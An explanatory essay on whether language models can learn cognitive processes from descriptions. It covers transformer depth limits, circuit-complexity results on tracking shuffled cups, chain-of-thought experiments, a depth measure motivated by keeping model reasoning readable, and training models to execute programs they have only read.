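# Can a model learn a cognitive process from descriptions of it when its architecture cannot execute that process?

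## What would it mean to learn a process from a description of it?

A large language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, trained to predict how a piece of text continues. Its training text contains trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. People wrote most of those words, and they often wrote about thinking. Teachers explain how to carry a digit, chess players explain how they search ahead, and novelists describe how a character pictures a room. A model trained on such text can usually repeat these explanations, but that doesn't show that it can carry out the processes they describe. Whether it can is puzzling when the network seems to lack the means, for example because the process takes more steps than its design allows or because it requires eyes. A "process" here is a particular sequence of internal steps that leads from an input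 to an output.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), notes that most English tokens correspond roughly to whole words, while tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An earlier draft of the textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual number of layers as 12 to 96 or more.

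Each layer does two things. An operation called attention mixes information between positions. For the token at position *i* it forms, in the simplest version, a weighted sum

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that the layer below produced at position *j*, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger the more similar the two vectors are. The sum runs over position *i* and everything before it, never over what comes later. A small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. At the top of the stack the last vector becomes a probability for every possible next token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the words "So long and thanks for" give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33.

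The numbers that fix this arithmetic are the weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them to compute any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. Both models are still transformers, with changes to the attention and to the connections between layers.

Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the longest stage, the network receives a stretch of real text and gives its probabilities for the next token. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then adjust the weights further in shorter stages, training the model on instructions paired with good responses, on people's preferences between two answers, and on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. The weights are frozen once training ends, and, as Jurafsky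 and Martin point out, whatever a model picks up from a user's prompt is gone when the conversation ends.

One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one token. To produce a sentence, the program appends that token to the input and runs the network again. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, write the loop as

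$$M(wU_1 \cdots U_{k-1}) = U_k$$

where *M* is the network, *w* is the question and $U_k$ is the *k*-th token of the output, which depends on the question and on every token written so far.

Within a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A vector at layer 20 can draw on layer 19 at its own and earlier positions, but on nothing from layer 21. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps fit into one pass when each step needs the result of the one before. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), calls this limit a fixed sequential depth. The loop offers a way around it, because a result from the top layer can re-enter at the bottom once the model has written it down. The tokens a model writes before its answer and reads back as input are called a chain of thought. Developers now train models to write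 one by default, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links such systems to marked gains in mathematics, coding and science.

### Five cups in a row

A small game can serve as an example of a process to describe and run. Five cups, A to E, stand in places 1 to 5. Each move rotates the cups in three of the places. For instance, the move 1→2→3→1 sends the cup in place 1 to place 2, the cup in place 2 to place 3, and the cup in place 3 to place 1. There are ten ways to choose three places and two directions of rotation, so there are twenty possible moves. Here are four of them, tracked by hand.

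| Move | Rotation | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1→2→3→1 | C A B D E |
| 2 | 3→4→5→3 | C A E B D |
| 3 | 1→4→2→1 | A B E C D |
| 4 | 2→5→3→2 | A E D C B |

Five cups have 120 possible orders, but the game reaches only half of them. Rotating three cups has the same effect as two successive swaps, so every reachable order is an even number of swaps from the start. An order one swap away, such as B A C D E, never comes up. All the even orders do come up, because any two successive swaps can be reproduced with at most two rotations. *Seven Coincidences and Sixty Symmetries* (2026), a mathematical paper on this family of rearrangements, gives the same counts of 60 orders and twenty rotations of three. A blind guess among the reachable orders is therefore right one time in 60.

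Counting how often each move occurs isn't enough, because the order of the moves matters. If moves 1 and 2 are swapped, the cups are at E A B C D after those two moves instead of C A E B D.

Researchers use games like this one because many other problems of keeping track, such as evaluating a logical formula, can be recast as reshuffling problems with five or more objects. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) chose the reshuffling of five objects as their model task in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* for this reason. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows how to turn any sequence of such reshufflings into a sequence of chess moves, so anyone who can track the chessboard can also track the cups.

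### Description, demonstration and trace

A writer can put this game into words as a description, a demonstration or a trace, and each gives a learner different information. A description states how the process works without applying it to a particular case, as in "keep a list of the cups in order, and at each move shift the three cups concerned and leave the other two alone." A demonstration pairs an input with its output, here the four moves with A E D C B, and may include the steps between. A trace is the written record of those steps for one case, here the right-hand column of the table.

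Next-token training requires something different of a network in each case. To predict the words "leave the other two alone", the network needs grammar and some familiarity with instructions of this sort, but it doesn't have to work out where any cup goes. To predict A E D C B straight after the list of moves, it needs the combined outcome of all four. There are 160,000 sequences of four moves, and more than ten trillion sequences of ten. Each step of a trace requires much less, because the previous order is already in the input. Sixty orders and twenty moves make 1,200 combinations, and a network that gets those right and reliably finds the latest order and the next move can continue a trace of any length.

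A description may still be useful teaching material, even if a network can become very good at predicting it without getting any closer to learning the process. Models train on descriptions and examples together, and Jurafsky and Martin observe that a model trained on many instructions seems to learn to follow instructions in general, beyond the tasks in the training set. If so, a description might call up steps that the network can already perform. Demonstrations may also convey less than they appear to. According to the same textbook, examples in a prompt can improve a model's performance even when their answers are wrong, which suggests that the model mainly uses them to identify the kind of task and the format of the reply.

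### The same answer by different routes

A correct final order does not show how anyone arrived at it. The neuroscientist David Marr introduced the standard terms for this distinction in 1982, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. Marr's computational level describes what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes how neurons, circuits or weights carry out those steps. At the computational level, for example, a cash register should give the same total whatever order the goods are scanned in, because the order of addition does not affect the sum, however the machine does its adding. The function, which maps inputs to outputs, belongs to the computational level, and the process belongs to the algorithmic level. Behaviour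 alone can be a poor guide to the process. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that much of the evidence for symbolic processes in human thought has lost its force because neural networks now behave in similar ways.

The cups show that very different processes can compute the same function. The description above tracks the cups move by move. Another process combines moves 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, 1→2→4→5→3→1, and moves 3 and 4 into another, 1→4→5→3→2→1, without looking at any cup, and then combines those two. The result is again A E D C B. All the combinations within a round can happen at the same time, so four moves take two rounds instead of four steps, and 1,024 moves take ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. A third process is to look up the answer in a table of all 160,000 sequences. When Li and colleagues trained language models on five-object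 reshuffling and examined their internal vectors, they found signs of this kind of grouping and no evidence of step-by-step tracking. A model can evidently learn the function without learning the process that a person would describe.

### Five senses of "cannot"

The statement that an architecture cannot execute a process is ambiguous, and people who disagree about it are sometimes making different claims.

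The most general claim is that, in a network with a fixed number of layers, no single setting of the weights carries out the process on every input, however long. Kraus and colleagues report that theorists believe this about tracking five reshuffled objects in one pass, although the belief rests on an unproved conjecture. A large enough network could still succeed on short games by storing every answer.

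A narrower claim is that a network of a fixed size cannot execute the process on inputs of a fixed length. Suppose that one layer can do one round of pairwise combination. Combining 1,024 moves then takes about ten layers, and combining a million takes about twenty. A four-layer model may have no weights that can combine 1,024 moves, while a forty-layer model does. A bigger network removes this kind of inability, but when input length is unlimited, it only increases the length at which the model fails.

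Suitable weights may also exist that training does not find. A function is expressible if some setting of the architecture's weights computes it, and learnable if training finds such weights in practice. Kraus and colleagues stress that the gap between the two can be large. Earlier proofs established that a transformer with a chain of thought can imitate any computer program, but they show only that the right weights exist. Kraus and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to write out their steps on tasks including reshuffling. These models did not generalize the method to problems longer than those in training, though changing how the steps were laid out improved the results.

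The training material may also never require the process. If there is an easier way to get the answer, training does not push the weights towards tracking. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) reports this problem in a public test of video understanding with 189 clips of cup games. Many clips showed transparent or dissimilar cups, so a single frame was enough to find the answer. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full set but 31% on the 65 clips with three identical cups and at least one shuffle, where a guess is right a third of the time. The sample is small and the finding is about a test, not training data, but the same reasoning should apply to training, since a network that can do well by recognising cups does not need to follow them.

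Finally, a system may lack a part that the process requires. A model that takes in only text cannot watch a cup being moved, and a model with frozen weights cannot learn from a mistake, if learning means a change that outlasts the conversation. Adding layers would not remove either limitation.

Strictly, the architecture is at fault only when no weights would let it run the process or when it lacks a necessary part. If training fails to find the right weights, or the text never requires them, the architecture could still have run the process. All five failures can look alike from the outside, since each may produce a wrong order of cups.

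### What would count as having learned it

Suppose a model has trained on many descriptions of the cup game. It might recite the rule. Given the four moves, it might reply "A E D C B" at once, or it might write down the order after each move and read off the last line. People would ordinarily call any of these knowing how the game works, but a model can do one without being able to do the others.

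Liu and Lee found something similar in their own test of 100 animated clips, in which three identical cups or cards change places five times in about twelve seconds. Every existing model they tested scored near chance. Several gave only an answer. Others described the scene in general terms (the cups are shuffled, the ball stays under one of them) and then guessed. Gemini-3-Pro wrote a list of swaps in which each step followed from the one before, but the swaps often didn't match those in the clip. Liu and Lee then trained an open model, Molmo2, to write down the path of the objects before answering, and it got more than 90% right.

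They connect the failures with the theoretical limit on a single pass. As they acknowledge, their proof concerns five or more objects and arbitrarily long sequences, but the models failed with three objects, and even with two, after only a few swaps. Some of the failing models also wrote out their reasoning rather than answering in a single pass. Faulty perception or inadequate training explains those scores better than the proof does.

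Of the three achievements, training on descriptions directly rewards only reciting the rule, which a model can do whether or not its architecture can execute the process. Philosophers would call this knowing that, as opposed to knowing how. The question of whether a model can learn a process its architecture cannot execute applies mainly to answers given at once, because the whole computation then has to fit inside the forward pass. If no setting of the model's weights can carry out the process, training on descriptions cannot produce one. The model may still answer correctly on short games by some other process, so a correct answer alone would not show that it had learned the one described.

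If the model writes the order after each move, each pass has to handle only one move. A network that could never track a thousand moves within its layers might then track them in text, one line at a time. It would still be unclear whether reading the rule is enough to teach the network that single step, or whether it needs traces to imitate.

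## Which processes can no training put inside a single pass?

Training changes only a model's weights $\theta$, which determine the function $f_\theta$ that one forward pass computes. If no $\theta$ makes $f_\theta$ equal to a function $g$, then no training text, however clear or plentiful, can produce a model that computes $g$ in one pass.

The logic is hard to dispute, but the premise that no weights will do requires proving a limit on everything that one pass can compute, and then showing that the task lies beyond it. Theorists have proved such a limit for transformers, but so far they have only conjectured that the five-cup game lies beyond it.

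### One pass as a shallow circuit

The proofs replace the network with a circuit, which consists of simple gates joined by wires that carry zeros and ones. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate if at least one is. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1, so a single gate can compute whether most of a million bits are 1. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. Because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a task with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. The task is in the class TC0 if some family of threshold circuits solves it with a depth that stays the same as *n* grows and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

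Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that everything one forward pass can compute lies in TC0. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add up the *n* terms of an attention sum, and the feedforward steps at all positions can run at once. Each layer therefore adds a constant amount of depth, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the input, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

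The proof assumes that the number of bits the network uses to store each value is proportional to log *n*, which is enough to point to any position in the text but not to pack the whole text into one vector. Real networks use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is even more restrictive once the text is long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the fact that transformers process all positions in parallel, which also makes them practical to train at scale. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have a similar limit.

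Moving a description from the training text into the prompt doesn't remove the limit, because the prompt is only more input to the same pass. It can still be useful, since a transformer with the right weights can follow some descriptions in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed one that takes a written specification of a constant-depth threshold circuit, along with an input, and executes the circuit without error. Their result covers descriptions that are this formal and processes that are shallow.

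Many processes need only shallow circuits. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists multiplication, division, sorting and the addition of *n* numbers among the tasks in TC0.

### Why the fifth cup matters

The 60 reachable orders of the five cups correspond to 60 rearrangements, which form a group called A5. Finding the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements is the word problem of A5. In the experiments below, a move can be any of the 60 rearrangements, not just the twenty rotations, so a move can also leave every cup in place.

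Some similar games are much easier for threshold gates. If each move turns a dial with 60 positions by some number of notches, the final position depends only on the total, which a shallow circuit can count. With four cups, the order of the moves matters, but the group breaks down into parts that a circuit can handle by counting in a fixed number of stages. Groups that break down this way are called solvable, and A5 is the smallest group that is not.

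*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) gives the two theorems that express this in terms of circuits. The word problem of every solvable group lies in TC0. The word problem of every nonsolvable group is complete for NC1, the class of tasks that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log *n*. Combining the cup moves in pairs is one such computation. "Complete" means that every other task in NC1 can be converted into this one with little computation, so a constant-depth solution for five cups would give a constant-depth solution for every task in the class.

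Most theorists believe that this is impossible, meaning that TC0 and NC1 are different classes, but nobody has proved it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* points out that nobody has even shown unconditionally that any problem with a polynomial-time algorithm lies outside TC0. The claim that no weights can track five cups through arbitrarily long games in one pass therefore depends on the conjecture that the two classes differ.

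A different version of this limit doesn't depend on a conjecture. If the number of bits used to store each value stays fixed as the text grows, one pass falls into AC0, a smaller class of circuits without threshold gates. These circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones much better than by guessing. He and colleagues nevertheless trained small transformers to do this in one pass on strings of up to 256 bits, and 15 of 18 training runs reached at least 99.7% accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about what happens as strings grow without limit, because ordinary computer arithmetic can easily count to 256.

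### The ceiling of a task

A proof that shallow circuits must fail on some inputs is compatible with their being right on nearly all of them. He and colleagues therefore consider the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach, which they call the ceiling of the task:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr\big[\,C(x,r) = y(x)\,\big]$$

Here *C* ranges over circuits of depth at most *d* with at most $n^s$ gates, *x* is a random input of length *n*, *y(x)* is the right answer, and *r* is a string of random bits that the circuit may use. The definition fixes *d* and *s* in advance because, for any single input length, a large enough circuit could store all the answers.

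They then distinguish three degrees of seriality. A task is inherently serial if every family of shallow circuits gets some input wrong. It is average-case serial if the best accuracy these circuits can reach stays below 1 by a fixed margin as inputs grow, and maximally serial if that accuracy falls to chance. Which degree applies depends on the group and the choice of moves.

| Game | Blind guess | Ceiling for long games | Degree |
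|---|---|---|---|
| Dial with 60 positions | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| Five cups, almost all moves leave them in place | varies | 1 | Inherently serial |
| Five cups, single swaps allowed (120 orders) | 1/120 | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| Five cups, even rearrangements only | 1/60 | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

When single swaps are allowed, a circuit can determine whether the number of swaps is odd or even. This rules out half of the 120 orders and doubles the chance of a correct guess. When nearly all moves do nothing, a circuit can pick out the few that change the order and combine them, so it will be wrong only on the rare games with many such moves.

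The entry for even rearrangements is the surprising one, since it means that a shallow circuit gains almost nothing even on a typical random game. Miles and Viola proved a result of this kind in 2013, and He and colleagues derive their version with a disguise. Take any game with moves $g_1, \ldots, g_n$, choose random rearrangements $h_0, \ldots, h_n$, and replace each move with

$$\tilde g_i = h_{i-1}^{-1}\, g_i\, h_i$$

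Each $h_i$ cancels against its inverse in the next move. The result of the disguised game is therefore $h_0^{-1}(g_1 \cdots g_n)h_n$, and anyone who knows $h_0$ and $h_n$ can recover the original result from it. The disguised moves themselves look entirely random. Now suppose that a shallow circuit did noticeably better than guessing on random games. Given a hard game, one could disguise it many times, run the circuit on all the copies at once and combine the results statistically, which adds only a constant amount of depth. The outcome would be a shallow circuit that gets every game right, contrary to the conjecture. (The proof uses a slightly stronger conjecture than usual: that shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length, and not just at infinitely many lengths.)

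### Three theorems about written steps

A fixed number of forward passes, each feeding the next, is still a shallow circuit. He et al. derive three theorems from this about any transformer, regardless of its training.

The first, Necessity, concerns a model that writes a chain of thought, which is then replaced with text unrelated to what it wrote, such as filler tokens or copies of the question. The model's answer then depends only on the question and is computed in a single pass, so its accuracy cannot exceed the single-pass ceiling. A model trained to answer without writing out its steps has the same limit.

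The Depth theorem concerns whether a shallow procedure can produce the chain. If the model answers from imitation chains written by such a procedure instead of from its own, its accuracy again cannot exceed the ceiling. The imitations must therefore differ from the real chains by at least as much as the model's accuracy with its own chains exceeds the ceiling. This difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of chains. For a model that gets 90% of long cup games right, it is at least about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tokens of a successful chain on such a task have to build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

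The model produces its answer in one pass over the question and the finished chain of thought, so a shallow circuit can compute the answer from these. Any work that doesn't fit into one pass must already be in the chain.

### How far two, four and eight layers can track

He and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers that they trained from scratch, with vectors of 512 numbers and two, four or eight layers. Some models learned to write out the order after each move and then answer, while others learned to answer in one pass. Each training run lasted 6,000 to 16,000 steps, with batches of 256 random games, and each test used 10,000 new games.

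Four-layer models that wrote out a chain got every five-cup game right at all lengths from 8 to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, against 1.67% for a blind guess. Models still needed the chain after reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded models that had only partly learned to write chains for 32 moves when their final answers were correct. Those models reached 71% to 80% accuracy with their chain and 1.4% to 1.9% without it.

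To give the models without a chain the best teaching signal they could devise, the researchers trained them to predict the correct order after every move. At test time, each prediction still had to come from a single pass. The researchers then measured how many moves a model could follow before its accuracy first fell below 90%. Two-layer models could follow about 8 moves, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. On whole games, accuracy had collapsed by 16 moves for two-layer models and by 64 for four-layer models, while eight-layer models were still right 89% of the time at 64.

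These distances grow faster than the number of layers. If each layer carried out one move, eight layers would track only eight moves, so the networks must be doing something other than the move-by-move process a person would describe. Grouping moves, which Li and colleagues found signs of, would explain the longer distances. Perfect pairing, with one round per layer, could in principle reach 256 moves in eight layers, so the trained models may fall short of what their depth allows.

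Several of the other results concern what models learn in training rather than what their architecture can express. The clearest involves the group A4 × Z5, which one can picture as four cups restricted to their 12 even orders, next to a dial with five positions. It has 60 states, like the five cups, but it is solvable, so its ceiling is 1. Models without a chain got only a quarter of the 128-move games right. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on simple counts, with at least 99.9% accuracy. That part narrows the 60 states to four, and the models guessed among those. A shallow circuit can compute the rest, but the models never learned it.

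Models trained on final answers alone did worse, staying at chance on all four groups tested, and even on the 60-position dial with eight moves. A single pass can compute that function, and the same architecture learned it when given the target at every move.

He and colleagues also trained four-layer models to write down only every second order, or every fourth, and so on. The models that wrote down every order solved the task, and all the others stayed at chance. They present this as evidence that a chain must grow with the input. But a chain that records every second order also grows with the input, and each step requires a single pass to combine only two moves, far fewer than the 30 the network can track. Depth can't be the reason, so the failure probably reflects the training as well.

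### Language models given the same game

The researchers also tested Qwen3, a family of open models released in 2025, on a written version of the five-cup task, using four sizes from 4 to 32 billion weights. Instead of cups, the prompt described an object with 60 named orientations and listed rotations to apply. For each rotation, it gave the result from every starting orientation, so the model had a complete description of the process and only had to look up each result in turn. They ran 200 games at each length.

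With up to 2,048 tokens of written reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model got 62% of the four-move games right, 29% of the eight-move games and 4% of the 16-move games. With filler instead of reasoning, or with neither, no model exceeded 3% for any game length.

This agrees with the theorems but tests them only weakly, because they don't rule out following four moves in one pass. An eight-layer network with specialised training can follow more than a hundred. The Qwen3 models also scored no more than 4% without a chain on the 60-position dial and on the four cups with the five-position dial, where the ceiling is 1. They had evidently not learned to do several lookups in one pass, whether or not the architecture allows it. The decline with a chain is also hard to attribute to the Depth theorem, since 2,048 tokens are more than enough to write down 16 orientations. Copying errors, or long-winded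 reasoning that hit the token limit, are more likely causes.

Mathematics problems gave a similar pattern. He and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and two years of the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, leaving it between 13% and 33%, with Qwen3-32B the most accurate. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 one. The researchers found similar results in 19 other versions of Qwen3 that they trained by reinforcement learning, some with random rewards.

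Keeping part of the chain preserved part of the accuracy. With only the first quarter, half or three quarters of its chain, Qwen3-32B got 13%, 33% and 60% of the 2024 AIME problems right. The kept part already contained the correct answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. At this model size, the final pass seems to do little more than find an answer already written in the chain.

### Is the model failing, or is the input strange?

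A model that has always answered after a chain of useful steps may do badly on a chain of filler because it has never seen one. The controls in the same paper suggest that this effect is large. The accuracy of four-layer models trained with a chain on the 60-position dial fell to 1 in 60 when the chain was erased, although models trained without a chain solved the same games in a single pass. On the odd-or-even task, the chain-trained models fell from 100% to 50%, while most of the models trained without a chain were nearly perfect. He and colleagues attribute these losses to how the chain-trained models produce their answers rather than to the tasks.

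The same must be true of short games with five cups. Four layers are enough for about 30 moves, yet the four-layer models that had learned to write chains scored no better than chance at eight moves without the chain. The conjecture implies that any model would fail at long games without a chain, but these models failed at short ones because of what they had learned.

He et al. expected Qwen3 to lose almost nothing on the solvable groups, but it lost as much as on the five cups, and they acknowledge that their prediction failed. They also had Qwen3-32B count marked items in a text. Filler lowered its score by 2 points at the shortest length and by 80 points at the longest, although counting is about the easiest task for a threshold circuit.

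The effect of shuffling the chain is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Putting the sentences of a mathematical chain in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Scrambling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, even though the answer appeared intact in 33% to 45% of the scrambled chains. The researchers built two networks by hand that wrote identical chains for the cup game. After shuffling, one still got every answer right and the other fell to chance, so a drop in accuracy may reflect how a network reads the chain rather than what the chain contains.

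The lost accuracy in mathematics may therefore come partly from problems that no model can solve in one pass and partly from problems that these models never learned to solve that way. Nobody knows how high a model could score on MATH-500 or AIME in a single pass. A fairer test would train the same models to answer directly, with as much help as possible, and compare the results, as He and colleagues did with their small networks. Even then, a model might fail because of its training rather than because the problem can't be solved in one pass.

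### Counting the steps in a real network

The ceiling describes what happens as inputs grow, but a developer might want a figure for one particular network. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation it can do between points that people can interpret, such as the tokens it reads and writes. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, are interested in this measure for safety reasons, since people can read long reasoning if it has to pass through written text.

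They measure length on a circuit whose gates each do one simple thing to real numbers, such as adding two of them, multiplying two of them or applying a curve to one. The depth of a network is then

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

where *C* ranges over the circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function as the network, and *P* over the paths through each circuit. A limit on size is necessary here as well, to exclude enormous tables of answers.

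Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer takes 4 steps: it multiplies four incoming numbers by weights (1 step, since all the multiplications happen at once), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and sets negative results to zero (1 step). The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but doesn't set negative results to zero, so it takes 3 steps. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

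The same procedure gives a general formula for a transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens of text and vectors of *D* numbers:

$$O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

The logarithms come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. A hand calculation gives these upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at the maximum text length.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
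| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model. By contrast, the depth of a recurrent network grows in proportion to the length of the text, because the network passes its internal state from each token to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does the calculation in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some ways of merging steps.

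Each step in the bound of 11,662 is a single addition, multiplication or similar operation, so the bound allows less silent thought than it may seem to. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten of these steps, and a single step in the cup game would take many more.

The figures are also only upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in the network's own circuit, and another circuit may compute the same function in far fewer. Finding the shallowest one is probably intractable. The count depends only on the architecture, so a Gemma 3 model has the same bound of 11,662 before and after training, and would have it even with all its weights set to zero. The bound rules out longer computations in a single pass, but it doesn't measure how much of the available depth a trained model uses.

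### Where the proofs stop

Every impossibility result here concerns inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal state that a transformer may easily solve small instances of the problems their theorem rules out, and the theorem does not give the input length at which transformers start to fail. For the five cups, the experiments suggest that a small, well-trained eight-layer network starts to fail at around a hundred moves. Many of the things people do in their heads take far fewer steps than that.

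The results also limit which functions a single pass can compute, rather than which processes it can run. If no weights compute a function in one pass, no process for computing it will fit. But a pass may be able to compute a function even when it can't run a particular process for doing so. For example, school textbooks teach addition from right to left, carrying as one goes. A pass of fixed depth can't run that process on numbers of unlimited length, because each column depends on the carry from the one before. It can still add them by working out the carries another way. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to ten or more and every column in between adds up to at least nine. In 2,996 + 7, the thousands column receives a carry because 6 + 7 is 13 and both columns in between add up to nine. A circuit can check this condition for all columns at once.

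It is also unclear how much ordinary thinking lies beyond the limit. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that a great deal does. They hypothesize that more parallel computation won't be enough for reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, and that progress will require more steps in sequence. Their definition of "inherently serial" is stricter than that of He and colleagues. A problem qualifies only if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it, even when the circuit's depth may grow as a power of log *n*. The five-cup game doesn't qualify, because pairwise combination solves it in log *n* rounds.

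Their best-supported examples are rather specialised. One is a cellular automaton called Rule 110, a row of cells updated by eight fixed rules. Computing the row after many updates is as hard as any problem with a polynomial-time algorithm. Another is a set of decision problems they constructed, in which even an approximately optimal choice requires serial computation. They also cite physics, on the grounds that colliding billiard balls can imitate any computer. All of this assumes that some polynomial-time problems can't be solved in parallel, which is also unproved.

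For mathematical questions, Liu and colleagues claim only that the problem is "likely inherently serial". They note that a school word problem can be drawn as a graph of quantities, each depending on earlier ones, and that evaluating arbitrarily large graphs like this is a known serial problem. But a typical school question has only a few quantities, so the theorem about large graphs doesn't apply to it. They also allow that parallel methods may handle most cases that come up in practice, or give approximate answers that are good enough.

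Among the kinds of thinking that people commonly write about, carrying digits computes a shallow function, but searching ahead is harder to classify. Merrill and Sabharwal, again relying on an unproved assumption, include general planning problems among those that one pass cannot solve perfectly. We can infer little from this about whether one pass can look three moves ahead in a particular chess position.

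## If the architecture can run a process, is a description enough to teach it?

Many processes, such as doubling a number and then dropping any minus sign, fit easily inside a single pass, so they can serve as a control. If a model trained on descriptions of these processes still can't carry them out, a lack of depth probably isn't the reason, and a failure on five cups might not come from the architecture either.

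In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test with small invented procedures. One, the "Blaankle", is the process just mentioned, so the Blaankle of −7 is 14. Because the name is made up, a model can learn what it means only from the researchers' training text. "Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how to shift each weight during training. The researchers wanted to know whether training on the text of a program can install the program in the weights.

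### Predicting an instruction and carrying it out

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right text a low probability. The declarative loss measures how well a model predicts the text of an instruction, and the execution loss measures how well it predicts the result of following that instruction:

$$L_{\text{decl}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(d_f \mid \text{request for } f)$$

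$$L_{\text{exec}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(f(x) \mid \text{name of } f,\ x)$$

Here $d_f$ is the text that defines the procedure *f*, *x* is an input and *f(x)* is the correct output.

Suppose two models can both recite the definition of a Blaankle perfectly, but when asked for the Blaankle of −7, one answers 14 and the other −14. Their declarative losses are equal, so further training on the definition would not favor the first model.

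The two losses depend on the same weights, so lowering one can change the other. The change helps if the network already retrieves the definition that belongs to a name and applies it to a number, because storing a new definition is then enough to produce new behaviour. Otherwise, the model may only recite the definition on request.

Training on instructions paired with results can build this link. A model trained on the definitions of a hundred procedures, along with solved problems for each, can lower its execution loss either by learning each procedure separately from its solved problems, without using the definitions, or by learning to apply definitions in general. Only the second approach lets it run a new procedure from its definition alone.

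### Teaching a model to run what it has read

Cook and colleagues assembled three sets of Python programs. The first contains 1,000 random arithmetic programs, which turn one whole number into another using operations such as addition, comparison and loops. The second contains 702 solutions to exercises from the programming website Leetcode. The third consists of three invented ciphers. In one, called Alice, each letter moves forward by a fixed shift plus its position in the text, so with a shift of 3, and counting positions from 0, "cab" becomes "feg". A later revision of the paper also covers formal grammars, sets of rules for building strings of symbols.

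Each program comes with word problems whose answers are the program's outputs on particular inputs. The models trained on both source code and solved problems for one group of programs, but only on source code for the other. The test problems came from the second group.

In the proactive curriculum, a model trains first on the programs that come with solved problems and then on the source code of the others. In the retroactive curriculum, it trains first on all the source code and then on the solved problems.

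After the proactive curriculum, Llama models could run some of the arithmetic programs they had seen only as source code, and larger models did better. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that performance was limited, but a model that had learned only to recite the definitions could have answered correctly only by luck.

This success depended on a lot of practice with other programs, because a model can learn a new procedure without examples only after it has learned to use instructions. In the main arithmetic experiment, the models trained on 9,000 solved problems, 90 for each of 100 programs, before they saw the source code of the remaining programs.

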